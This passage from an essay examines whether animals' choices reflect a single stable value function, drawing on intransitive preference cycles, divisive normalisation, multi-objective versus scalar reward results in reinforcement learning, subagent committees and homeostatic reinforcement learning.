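The scores 1, 2 and 3 have gaps of 1 between them. For gaps of a and b, the same argument requires φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b), and an increasing function can satisfy this for all a and b only if it is a straight line. Tversky proved more generally that with three or more features, each of which may have a different φ, the rule is sure to be transitive only if every φ is a straight line.

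With two features, the preferences can fit a stable value even if the functions are curved, as long as one function is a stretched copy of the other, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t. The chooser then prefers x to y when φ₂(t(x₁ − y₁)) > φ₂(y₂ − x₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, this means that tx₁ + x₂ > ty₁ + y₂, so tx₁ + x₂ is a stable value.

*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (Sulis and Khan, 2023) gives an example in which two features produce a cycle. One author rates ice creams from 0 to 100 for taste and for the acid reflux they cause. Double-fudge chocolate scores 100 on both, double chocolate 75, chocolate 50 and pistachio 25. He chooses the better-tasting one unless the two differ in reflux by more than 50, when he chooses the one that causes less. He therefore prefers double-fudge to double chocolate, double chocolate to chocolate, chocolate to pistachio, and pistachio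 to double-fudge. In Tversky's terms, differences in taste count in proportion to their size, while differences in reflux count for almost nothing up to 50 and decisively above it, so stretching the scale of either feature cannot make the two patterns match.

His rule also doesn't settle which of three flavours to choose. For each of double-fudge, chocolate and pistachio, he prefers one of the other two. He says he would take the chocolate, because it balances pleasure and pain. But if the menu had double chocolate instead of chocolate, he would take the pistachio. His preferences between pairs don't determine these choices, so he needs a further principle.

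An animal can compare options directly without its preferences forming a cycle. Sulis and Khan quote the economists Butler and Pogrebna, who say that transitivity must hold if each option has a value independent of the alternatives, or if comparing their features leads to an equivalent value. A bird could compare patches one feature at a time and still rank them by a weighted total. So a critic of the stable value function has to show both that an animal compares features directly and that its response to differences is curved, or has a threshold, in a way that no fixed scores can reproduce.

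### Signals that alter one another

Cycles can also arise when each option has a single strength, if the presence of one option changes the strength of another. Suppose an animal always goes to the strongest option available, and A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, but the presence of C cuts A's strength by 2.5. Offered two options at a time, the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

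| Menu | Pull of A | Pull of B | Pull of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | – | A |
| B and C | – | 2 | 1 | B |
| A and C | 0.5 | – | 1 | C |
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | B |

At each choice, every option has some value, and the animal takes the option with the highest value. But its choices between pairs form a cycle, so no fixed set of values fits them all. Its choices also violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The animal never takes B when offered only A and B, but always takes B when C is added.

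A defender might again widen the function's input, this time to include whether C is present. That would be reasonable if a few such interactions, measured separately, predicted many choices, but it would give up the claim that A has the same value on every menu.

The interaction must be asymmetric to produce a cycle. If A also cut C's pull by 2.5, the pulls would be 0.5 and −1.5, and A would win by 2, as it would with no interaction. For C to beat A, it must weaken A by over 2 more than A weakens C. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* makes this point about worms, in which one odour can turn attraction to a second into repulsion while the second has no such effect on the first. It adds that one asymmetric pair among three options is enough to produce a cycle.

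Asymmetry alone isn't enough to produce a cycle, though. Suppose C cut the pull of every rival by 2.5. It would then beat B as well as A, giving the order C, A, B. Fixed scores fit these choices: 3 for A, 2 for B, and 3.5 for C (its own pull of 1 plus the 2.5 it subtracts from any rival). A cycle requires an interaction that depends on which two options are being compared.

#### Divisive normalisation

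Neurons often respond to an input in proportion to its share of the total input to them or their neighbours. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation, and many use it to explain why the brain's response to an option depends on the menu. In the simplest version, the signal for an option is its value divided by the sum of the values on the menu. Most models add a constant to that sum. If A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 1, the signals for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4 when only those two are on the menu, and 0.5 and about 0.33 when C is added.

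All the signals shrink together, so their order stays the same and this version can't produce a cycle. But it can break regularity if the choice is noisy. Suppose the odds of taking one option over another are e raised to 20 times the difference between their signals. When the menu has only A and B, the animal takes B 1.8% of the time. Adding C brings the signals of A and B closer together, which raises B's share to 3.4%, while the animal takes C only about once in 800 choices. A breach of regularity therefore shows that an option's signal depends on the menu, but not that the underlying values lack a fixed order.

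Preferences can form a cycle when a chooser divides different parts of an option's value by different amounts. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) shows this for a chooser that normalises each feature separately before adding them up. When the bird chooses between patches A and B, A's signal is 3/5 + 1/4 + 2/3, or about 1.52, and B's is 2/5 + 3/4 + 1/3, or about 1.48. B beats C and C beats A by the same two totals, so the bird's preferences form the same cycle as under the majority rule.

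*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version of normalization in which the divisor depends on the neuron. In its model of how worms smell, one odour dampens the response to another only in a neuron that senses both. If odour C shares a neuron with odour A but not with odour B, adding C weakens A relative to B and can reverse the preference between them. If C overlaps equally with both, or with neither, the preference stays the same. Cohen and colleagues chose simulation parameters to resemble the worms' behaviour, but did not fit them to the data. The simulations therefore show that this mechanism can produce such reversals, but are weaker evidence that it accounts for their size.

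Two odours that share a neuron dampen each other's effect on it, so a cycle can arise only if one depends on that neuron more than the other does. For example, suppose A's pull of 3 comes entirely from the shared neuron, while C's pull of 1.6 comes half from that neuron and half from another. If presenting both odours together cuts the shared neuron's response to each to a quarter, A's pull falls to 0.75 and C's falls only to 1, so C beats A. If B has a pull of 2 and shares no neuron with either, it loses to A but beats C, which completes the cycle.

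### The general condition

Animals also have preferences over things that vary continuously, such as temperature and humidity. We can represent these preferences with an arrow at each combination of values. The arrow points in the direction the animal would most like to move, and its length shows how strong the preference is. The gain from a small step is the arrow's length multiplied by the distance the animal moves in the arrow's direction, and the animal takes the step if the gain is positive.

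Suppose the arrows come from a single value function, so that each points in the direction in which value rises fastest and its length is the rate of increase. The gain along any path is then the value at the end minus the value at the start, so the net gain around any closed path is zero. Conversely, if every closed path has a net gain of zero, all paths between two points have the same gain. We can then give one point a value of 0 and define the value of every other point as the gain from travelling there from the first point. Physicists define voltage in the same way, since the work needed to move a charge through a static electric field doesn't depend on the route.

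Most sets of arrows fail this condition. A simple example has the arrow (−y, x) at each point (x, y). To the right of the centre the arrow points up, above the centre it points left, to the left it points down, and below it points right. An animal that moves anticlockwise in a circle of radius 1 always travels along an arrow of length 1. It therefore gains 2π, or about 6.28, on each lap, and ends where it started. No function can rise all the way around a circle and return to its original value. (Seeing an animal walk in a circle is much weaker evidence, because its needs may have changed on the way.)

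The zero-gain condition is stricter than necessary if we care only about which steps the animal takes. Suppose x and y are positive amounts of two foods and the arrow is (y, 2x). The net gain around most closed paths isn't zero. But dividing each arrow by xy changes only its length and gives (1/x, 2/y), which is the gradient of ln x + 2 ln y. The animal takes exactly those steps that increase this function, so its preferences contain no cycle. A non-zero net gain rules out any value function that reproduces the strengths of preference. If the animal would willingly take each step around some loop, as in the circle, then no value function can fit even its choice of steps.

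#### Measuring how cyclic preferences are

An experimenter usually has a list of pairs of options and a strength of preference for each pair, such as how many more times out of ten an animal takes one option than the other. Jiang and colleagues give a method, designed mainly for ranking things like films from many people's ratings, that splits such data into a ranking part and a cyclic part. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the observed strengths with the smallest possible sum of squared errors. The differences between scores are the ranking part, and the errors are the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the data.

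The animal whose pulls interact prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1, and C to A by 0.5. Doubling these strengths gives 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5 around the loop. Differences between fixed scores always sum to zero around a loop, so they can't account for any of that total. The errors are smallest when the 5 is spread evenly, with 5/3 on each pair.

| Preference | Observed | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
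|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 0.67 | 8.33 |

The best ranking puts A first and C last, but it accounts for only 7% of the squared strength. In these units, C cuts A's pull by 5. The sum around the loop is also 5, because the fixed pulls cancel out, so the method measures the size of the interaction correctly. However, it can't identify which pair interacts, because it spreads the cyclic part over all three pairs even though only A and C interact.

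A large cyclic part doesn't always mean a preference cycle. If the animal preferred A to C by 1, instead of C to A, its choices would follow the order A, B, C, but the sum around the loop would still be 3, and the cyclic part would make up 3 of the 9 units. Random error in a small sample also produces some cyclic part, so an experimenter would have to compare the result with what random error alone would produce.

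The same calculation can test whether an animal has a common currency. If a monkey will exchange one drop of grape juice for three of apple, and one of apple for two of water, a common currency requires it to exchange one of grape for six of water. In logarithms, this means that the strengths must sum to zero around a loop. Jiang and colleagues show that, when every pair of goods is exchangeable, goods have a "universal equivalent", an abstract form of money, if and only if every set of three passes this test.

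An experimenter who hasn't tested every pair can miss longer loops. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not. They also describe data whose inconsistencies are mostly local. For example, a group of gourmets might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that everything in the second group is better than anything in the first. An animal with preferences like these would have a stable value function for choices between the groups but not within them.

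### Whether such rules approximate maximising

Defenders of a single value function can accept all these results and reply that the rules approximate maximising with less computation. The majority rule does approximate it quite well. If each option's scores on three features are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the rule picks the option with the higher total about 84% of the time. Its mistakes mostly involve options with similar totals, where they matter least. The bird also never has to decide how much safety a given amount of food is worth.

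Tsetsos and colleagues go further and argue that a rule that produces cycles can do better than adding up the features. In their model, selective integration, the chooser compares two options one feature at a time, multiplies the lower score by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, and then adds each score to that option's running total. For patches A and B the totals are 6 − w and 6 − 3w, so A wins by 2w. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so any w above zero produces a cycle.

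Discounting the lower score helps because the brain adds noise while it keeps the totals. Suppose one patch scores 3, 2 and 1 and another scores 2, 1 and 2, for totals of 6 and 5. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 affects the difference between the totals, a chooser that adds the scores picks the better patch 69% of the time. With w = 1 the totals are 5 and 2, and the chooser is right 93% of the time with the same noise. Discounting can favour the worse option when that option wins on more features by small margins. In simulations with 12 pairs of samples, Tsetsos and colleagues found that the most accurate w was zero without noise in the totals and rose as that noise increased. When they added noise to the scores themselves, the best w fell again, because the apparent winner on each feature was less often the true one.

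The argument depends on a limit to how strongly neurons can respond. Amplifying both scores equally would also make the late noise matter less, and it wouldn't cause cycles. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that this could work better if the amplification were strong enough, but they assume it would take too much energy. The assumption is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

In those experiments, 93 people watched two streams of bars and tried to pick the stream with the greater average height, with a bonus for accuracy. In one experiment, when the two averages were equal, people chose 61–63% of the time the stream that had the taller bar in more of the individual comparisons. In another, each of 21 people repeatedly compared the same three imaginary job candidates, whose bars stood for intelligence, motivation and experience. Eleven of them showed a statistically significant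 cycle in their majority choices. One of the eleven cycled in the opposite direction to the model's prediction, as would be expected of someone who gave large differences more than proportional weight.

Someone whose ranking is consistent within each trial but changes between trials can also produce a cycle in majority choices, as a group of voters can. Only three of the 21 people failed a stricter test that rules out this explanation. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that nothing in such a controlled task would make people's rankings change enough. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model* (2017) reinterprets selective integration in terms of random utility, in which the chooser draws a new set of values for each choice. A defender who explains the cycles this way keeps transitivity within each choice but gives up a stable value function.

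The results favour selective integration over some simpler rules. People tended to prefer a stream with variable bars to a steadier one with the same average. The majority rule predicts no preference, and normalising each feature by its total predicts a preference for the steadier stream. Showing the bars more slowly didn't remove the bias towards the frequent winner, and showing more of them increased it, which would be surprising if people were only taking a short cut under pressure. People with more late noise also discounted the lower bars more heavily, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 across the four experiments. This is consistent with people adapting to their own noise, but a correlation can't show that the noise causes the discounting.

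Other work supports parts of this explanation. *Do humans make good decisions?* (Summerfield and Tsetsos, 2014) suggests that inconsistent choices may result from efficient coding, in which the brain responds more strongly to the inputs it expects. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* found that a model with fixed values described people's choices between two options well, but couldn't explain how an unavailable third option changed their preference between those two.

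This defence explains cyclic choices as a side effect of pursuing a single quantity. In the bar experiments that quantity was average height, which the experimenters chose and told people to maximise. The cycles didn't lower the average height of the streams people chose, since they arose only between streams with equal averages. No one sets a target for a wild animal, so anyone who says its cyclic choices approximate maximising some value has to identify that value without relying on those choices, for instance by measuring how the options affect survival and reproduction.

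## The case for several objectives kept apart

Some critics of the single value function argue, without relying on cycles, that an animal pursues several objectives, such as food, water and safety, and never converts them into one quantity. On this view, each option has a vector of values, with one number for each objective.

Suppose a desert mouse can move to one of three sites. A seed field offers ten days of food and no water (10, 0). A spring offers ten days of water and no food (0, 10). A gully offers four days of each (4, 4).

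One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A gully with (5, 4) would dominate the one with (4, 4), but none of the three sites dominates another. The mouse therefore needs a further rule to choose among them.

| Rule | What the mouse compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × food + (1 − w) × water | Field or spring |
| Minimum | Days of whichever is scarcer | Gully |
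| Thresholds | How many needs the site covers for at least 3 days | Gully |
| Strict priority | Water, with food only to break ties | Spring |

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define reinforcement-learning versions of the last three rules. The weighted sum never picks the gully, whatever w is between 0 and 1. The gully always scores 4, while the field scores 10w and the spring scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5. A balanced site could win only if it offered at least five days of each, because (5, 5) is midway between the field and the spring.

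Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use this limitation to argue against theories that explain behaviour with a single number. If the undominated options form a curve that bends inwards, as they do here, no weighting will favour the options in the bend.

### One number for needs that can't replace each other

Both rules still give each site a single score. The minimum rule uses the smaller of a site's two numbers, so a mouse that follows it scores the sites 0, 0 and 4 and takes the highest. The threshold rule counts the needs each site covers. A mouse that chooses the gully therefore can't be adding the two numbers with fixed weights, but it could still be maximising a single value.

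Economists have a standard formula, the constant-elasticity function, that covers everything between adding and taking the minimum. With equal weights it is

V = (½ × food^ρ + ½ × water^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ can be any number up to 1. When ρ is 1, V is the average of the two amounts, and food and water are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, V approaches the square root of food × water. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, V approaches the smaller amount, and food and water become perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

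The formula implies an exchange rate between food and water that depends on how much of each the mouse already has. A little extra food is worth (water/food)^(1 − ρ) times as much water. For a mouse with eight days of food and two of water, the extra food is worth an equal amount of water when ρ is 1, a quarter as much when ρ is near 0, a sixteenth as much when ρ is −1, and no water under the minimum rule.

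The gully becomes the best site once ρ falls below about 0.76. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the field and the spring score only 2.5 each. But food can still make up for having no water, since a field with 17 days of food would beat the gully. A mouse that prefers a balanced site may just value each extra unit of food or water less than the one before.

Water becomes irreplaceable only when ρ is below zero. At ρ = −1, a mouse with two days of water has a value below 4 however much food it gets, so it will always prefer a site with five days of both food and water. A smooth, stable, single-valued function can therefore describe the kind of need that critics have in mind, and their claim that a single value makes every good replaceable is false. Irreplaceable needs disprove only the narrower claim that goods have fixed exchange rates.

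### Strict priority

Of the four rules in the table, only strict priority can produce preferences that no real-valued function represents, and only if the quantities vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the example in 1954. Suppose the water-first mouse can have any real-numbered amount of water or food, and that some score fits its preferences.

1. At any level of water, one day of food scores higher than none. There is a gap between the two scores, and every gap on the number line contains a fraction.
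2. A higher level of water has a gap of its own, which lies entirely above the first, because any extra water outranks any amount of food.
3. Each level of water would therefore have a fraction that belongs to no other level. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists.

Debreu also proved that a complete and transitive preference over such quantities always has a score if it is continuous, meaning that small enough changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. The water-first mouse violates this condition. When water is equal, it prefers a day of food to none, but adding any water, however little, to the option without food reverses that preference.

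A single score can represent a weaker kind of priority. Suppose the mouse puts water first only until it has a three-day supply, and after that cares only about food. Its score is its water supply in days when that is below 3, and 3 plus the amount of food otherwise. This seems more likely in a real animal than a priority that never lapses.

Real animals also can't tell every level of water apart. If a mouse sorts both supplies into whole days from 0 to 10, the score 11 × water + food reproduces strict priority exactly, which removes Debreu's obstacle. But this works only if the mouse sorts amounts into fixed steps. Suppose it instead ignores differences in water of less than half a day and chooses by food in those cases. Three sites offer 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2 days of water, with 1, 2 and 3 days of food respectively. The mouse prefers the 2.6-day site to the 3.0-day one and the 2.2-day site to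 the 2.6-day one, both for their food, but it prefers the 3.0-day site to the 2.2-day one for its water. This preference cycle has the same structure as the rule for choosing ice creams by taste and reflux, and it is a worse obstacle to a single value function than Debreu's.

Strict priority can also arise with only a few possible outcomes if the animal faces gambles, because probabilities vary continuously. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. No scalar expected utility can represent this preference, because it violates the continuity axiom: no gamble that includes the terrible outcome is exactly as good as a middling safe outcome. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but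 not continuity, a list of expected utilities still represents them, provided one compares the first entries and moves down the list only to break ties.

An animal that felt this way about hawks would accept no extra risk of being eaten, however small, for any number of matings. Animals that display in the open to attract mates don't have this preference. Even if one did, it couldn't detect differences in risk below some size. If the smallest difference it could detect were 1 in 1,000 and everything else it cared about were worth between 0 and 10, an ordinary penalty of 10,000 for being eaten would produce the same choices.

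### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar dispute. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities, in animals as well as machines, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For a squirrel, for example, the reward might be survival time, reproductive success or freedom from pain. The paper adds that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

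Vamplew and colleagues reply that organisms show no sign of a single reward. Animals want food, drink, company and sex rather than fitness itself. Even the appetite for salt depends on several signals, which come from taste receptors, ingestion and detectors of blood concentration.

They also argue that pain and hunger couldn't share one reward signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because one reward could fall sharply for every second of pain and slowly as the body's reserves ran down. An animal that maximised the sum would pull its foot off a thorn at once and look for food by evening.

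Hamidi and Deacon's argument about dopamine is better. Dopamine neurons mostly respond when a reward is better than expected, so they signal an error in prediction and not, as some researchers think, the reward itself. A brain could use one kind of error signal to learn about many separate objectives. Hamidi and Deacon also cite a 2024 report that individual dopamine neurons carry errors about different features of a situation, and a 2025 description of several independent pathways that carry signals from the body to the dopamine system. These findings count against a single reward signal that reaches the whole brain, but they don't show whether the separate signals combine before the animal acts.

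The strongest point in Vamplew and colleagues' paper is that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust immediately when its priorities change. Suppose one patch gives 3 units of food and 1 of water, and another gives 1 of food and 3 of water. A hungry animal weights food at 0.8 and water at 0.2, so the patches are worth 2.6 and 1.4. If it stores only these totals and then becomes thirsty, so that the weights swap, it can't work out the new values from the old ones. An animal that stored the amounts of food and water separately can calculate that the patches are now worth 1.4 and 2.6.

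This is a good reason for a brain to keep separate records of food and water, but not to keep them separate when choosing. The animal in the example still picks the patch with the higher weighted total.

#### What a scalar reward can express

The formal results concern a more precise claim, the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is true of a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy the five axioms set out earlier. The first four guarantee a single score for whole histories. The reward for each step could then be the change in that score, but computing it might require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, guarantees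 a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues treat goals as separate from behaviour, so a person who chooses inconsistently may be pursuing a consistent goal badly. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it limits what the theorem can show about animals, because researchers mostly infer animals' goals from their behaviour.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) discusses a goal from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no scalar Markov reward can express. Suppose the mouse visits two patches and can eat or drink at each. It does well if it eats at one and drinks at the other, in either order, and badly if it does the same thing at both. Let the rewards for eating and drinking be e₁ and d₁ at the first patch and e₂ and d₂ at the second. If the two good strategies are equally good, then e₁ + d₂ = d₁ + e₂ =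 M. The totals for the bad strategies, e₁ + e₂ and d₁ + d₂, add up to 2M, so at least one bad strategy must earn at least M, which is as much as the good ones earn.

Miura shows that a reward with two parts, each with a minimum, solves the problem. For the mouse, the minimums would be one meal and one drink. But a scalar reward also works if the state includes hunger and thirst, since eating can then earn a reward only when the mouse is hungry and drinking only when it is thirsty. Bowling and colleagues mention a similar fix that adds to the state. An engineer might have to build this memory into a machine, but an animal's body already carries information about its last meal.

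Rewards with several parts can also be too flexible. Miura proves that they can single out any set of fixed, non-random strategies, as long as no excluded strategy produces the same behaviour as an included one. The proof may use as many parts as there are excluded strategies. Two possible actions in each of ten places give 1,024 strategies, so a theorist free to invent objectives could need over a thousand of them, without explaining the behaviour. Objectives, like internal states, are informative only if the researcher specifies them in advance.

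Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective rule's whole ranking of strategies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, the minimum, threshold and strict-priority rules do not meet this condition. This is consistent with the earlier point that the minimum is itself a scalar, because Skalse and Abate apply each rule to expected totals. Suppose the mouse tosses a coin to choose between the field and the spring. Its expected totals are five days of food and five of water, so their version of the minimum rule ranks the coin toss above the gully, even though the mouse will end up with either no water or no food.

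A mouse that cares about the smaller of its actual reserves would value the coin toss at 0 and go to the gully. A scalar reward can express this goal if the reserves are part of the state. The reward at each step is the change in the smaller reserve, so a mouse with four days of food and two of water gets 1 for another day of water and 0 for another day of food. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total change in the smaller reserve.

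Skalse and Abate also note that any single fixed, non-random strategy is optimal under some reward. They set this result aside because an engineer often can't find the best strategy and needs the reward to rank the others correctly. A biologist sees roughly one strategy per animal and never sees how the animal would rank the rest. Their theorem therefore restricts what goals an animal could have, but it would be hard to use against a scalar account of any animal's observed behaviour.

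#### Limits that an animal must stay within

Hamidi and Deacon make the most careful recent case against scalar reward in organisms. They argue that drives act as limits to stay within, because too much heat or too little water kills. They give gathering food while keeping risk within a fixed limit as an example of a goal that can violate the independence axiom.

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death each day at or below 1%.

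| Place | Food per day | Risk of death per day |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 2% |
| Hedge | 4 | 1% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The animal prefers the hedge to the field because the field exceeds its risk budget. This preference reverses when each option is mixed equally with the burrow. Half hedge and half burrow gives 2 units of food at a risk of 0.5%, while half field and half burrow gives 5 units at a risk of 1%. Both mixtures are within the budget, so the animal prefers the one with the field. Its best strategy is to toss a coin each morning between the field and the burrow. Maximising a scalar reward never requires a coin toss, because if a mixture is optimal, so is at least one of the options in it.

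Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and accept that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. It is unclear whether animals have such goals. The reversal depends on a limit on an average, but Hamidi and Deacon appeal to limits on what actually happens. A lizard that overheats dies, even if its expected temperature was safe. A scalar account can treat death as a state after which no more reward arrives, which is consistent with independence.

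It is also unclear why selection would favour a fixed risk budget. An animal with a budget of 1% would refuse a risk of 1.01% for any amount of food, but would accept a risk of 1% for a crumb. An animal that weighed food against danger would usually leave more offspring. To show that an animal has a fixed budget, an experimenter would have to find it choosing at random between the field and the burrow while its reserves stayed the same. Alternating between them isn't enough, because an animal maximising a single value function would also go out when hungry and stay in when full.

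Hamidi and Deacon also argue that the completeness axiom fails, because evolution produces organisms in different niches that no single scale can rank. Grass, for example, isn't better or worse than grasshoppers. That may be true, but the axiom concerns one agent's preferences, and a grasshopper never has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. The argument therefore doesn't show that any organism has incomplete preferences.

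Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same axiom with better examples, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, for which a person might have no common measure. They conclude that researchers should know what a scalar reward rules out when they use one, not that scalar rewards are useless.

A person can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. If she is exactly indifferent between a walk and breakfast, adding a slice of toast to the breakfast should make her prefer breakfast. If she can't compare the two, she may still have no preference after the toast is added.

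### The organism as a committee

One way to get incomplete preferences is to model the organism as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee has a rule for combining them. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed a committee in which every member must approve any change.

Suppose a hermit crab has one drive for room and another for armour, and swaps shells only if the new shell is no worse for either drive. It can choose among three shells, scored for room and armour: a roomy one (3, 1), a roomier one (4, 1) and a strong one (1, 3). The crab will swap the roomy shell for the roomier one, but it won't swap either of them for the strong shell, or the strong shell for either of them. Its preferences are exactly those of Pareto dominance.

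No single score fits these preferences if "no preference" means equal scores. The strong shell would need the same score as both the roomy shell and the roomier one, so those two would also have equal scores, yet the crab prefers one of them. But the preferences contain no cycle, because every swap raises the score of at least one drive and lowers neither. The sum of the two scores therefore always rises, and the crab can never return to a shell it gave up.

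With enough members, a veto committee can reproduce any incomplete preference over finitely many options, as long as the preference is transitive and free of cycles. Wentworth has suggested that human behaviour looks like that of such a committee, since people's choices often depend on what they already have. A defender of a single value function can treat the current shell as part of the crab's state and give that shell a bonus large enough to prevent the refused swaps. If the crab has no shell and finds the roomy and the strong one side by side, it has to take one, but neither the veto nor the two drives' preferences determine which.

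Describing an organism as a committee therefore predicts little without a rule for combining its members' preferences. Majority voting can produce a preference cycle, as it did in the bird with three features, but a committee with vetoes can't. Adding the members' utilities with fixed weights gives a single value function. Explaining cyclic choices by inner conflict requires majority voting or a similar rule, and is incompatible with relying on Wentworth's argument.

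A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Skalse and Abate compare with their own, gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The conditions are that the group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. An organism such as the mouse can violate the second condition. If one member counts days of food and another counts days of water, both are indifferent between five days of each and the coin toss between the field and the spring. The mouse shouldn't be, because it needs food and water at the same time.

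#### Whether committees would evolve or last

Wentworth has also conjectured that committee-like behaviour will generally evolve through committee-like structure. If selection adjusts the drives of a veto committee, every variant will still have preferences without cycles. In most other designs, a small mutation would be likely to introduce a cycle and waste resources. This is a plausible advantage over a brain with a separate connection for each pair of options. But a single value function has the same advantage, since any change to its scores also leaves a ranking without cycles. The argument supports brains that store values over brains that store pairwise choices, but it doesn't show how many values they store.

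Wentworth later changed his mind about veto committees. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a colleague, argues that incomplete preferences make a committee worse off by its members' own standards. In its example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

| Utility for | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
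| David | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree beforehand that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

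Suppose that without the agreement David and John end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The agreement might change the chances to 20%, 30% and 50%, which would raise David's average utility from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. If they keep making such agreements until none would help, they will have a complete ranking and behave like a single utility maximiser.

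The post acknowledges several gaps in this argument. John and David look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, and unless they expect the same offers, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the loss results from one short-sighted veto rule, not from incomplete preferences themselves. A committee that expected an offer of pepperoni could approve the whole plan of going from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves both members better off. It could do so and still have no general preference between anchovy and the other two.

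Drives in a brain can't make agreements, but the post suggests that evolution might achieve the same result by adjusting an animal's preferences in advance. The adjustment wouldn't have to benefit every drive. If the strong shell would save a crab from a predator and give it only slightly less room, a crab whose drive for room blocked the swap would tend to have fewer young. Selection would then favour crabs that weigh room against armour, unless the extra nerve cells needed to do so reduced the number of young more than blocked swaps did.

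## The case for regulating internal needs

Committee models take each drive's preferences as given. Physiology could explain them, since an animal wants food and water for their effects on its body.

In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the processes that keep body temperature, blood sugar and similar variables steady. The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on this idea in 1943. When a variable moves away from its set point, the level at which the body keeps it, the animal has a drive and learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. A thirsty rat that gets water by pressing a lever will therefore press it again.

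Ashby, the cyberneticist whom Heylighen follows, described a less demanding aim. He called a variable essential if an animal dies when that variable goes outside certain limits. In the 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine of four connected units. Whenever a variable went outside its limits, the machine changed its settings at random until every variable was back within its limits. An animal that worked this way would have no reason to prefer the middle of the safe range to its edge. A score of 1 when every variable is within limits and 0 otherwise describes this animal's aim, but can't be used to predict what it does while it is safe.

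### Reward as a fall in drive

Hull's theory couldn't explain why animals work for signals of food, which don't reduce hunger, or why they act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, fill these gaps by combining it with reinforcement learning. Their model has four parts:

- The internal state H lists the current levels h₁, …, h_N of the regulated variables.
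- The set point H* lists their ideal levels.
- The drive D(H) measures the distance between the two. It is the m-th root of the sum of |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ over all the variables, where n and m control its shape.
- An outcome K, such as a meal, changes the internal state from H to H + K. Its reward is the fall in drive, D(H) − D(H + K).

In the simplest useful case, n is 2 and m is 1, so the drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose the set points for food and water are both 10, and an animal can take three units of either.

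| Food, water | Drive now | Drive after food | Reward for food | Drive after water | Reward for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 40 | 13 | 27 | 37 | 3 |
| 10, 4 | 36 | 45 | −9 | 9 | 27 |

The animal prefers food in the first state and water in the second, although the drive function and the set points are the same in both. In this model, the value of three units of food depends on the animal's internal state, while the value of each internal state is fixed at the negative of its drive. The model still has a scalar value function, with internal state as one of its inputs, so it rules out preference cycles within any one state.

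In this model, food also cannot replace water, because an animal with 4 units of water has a drive of at least 36 no matter how much it eats.

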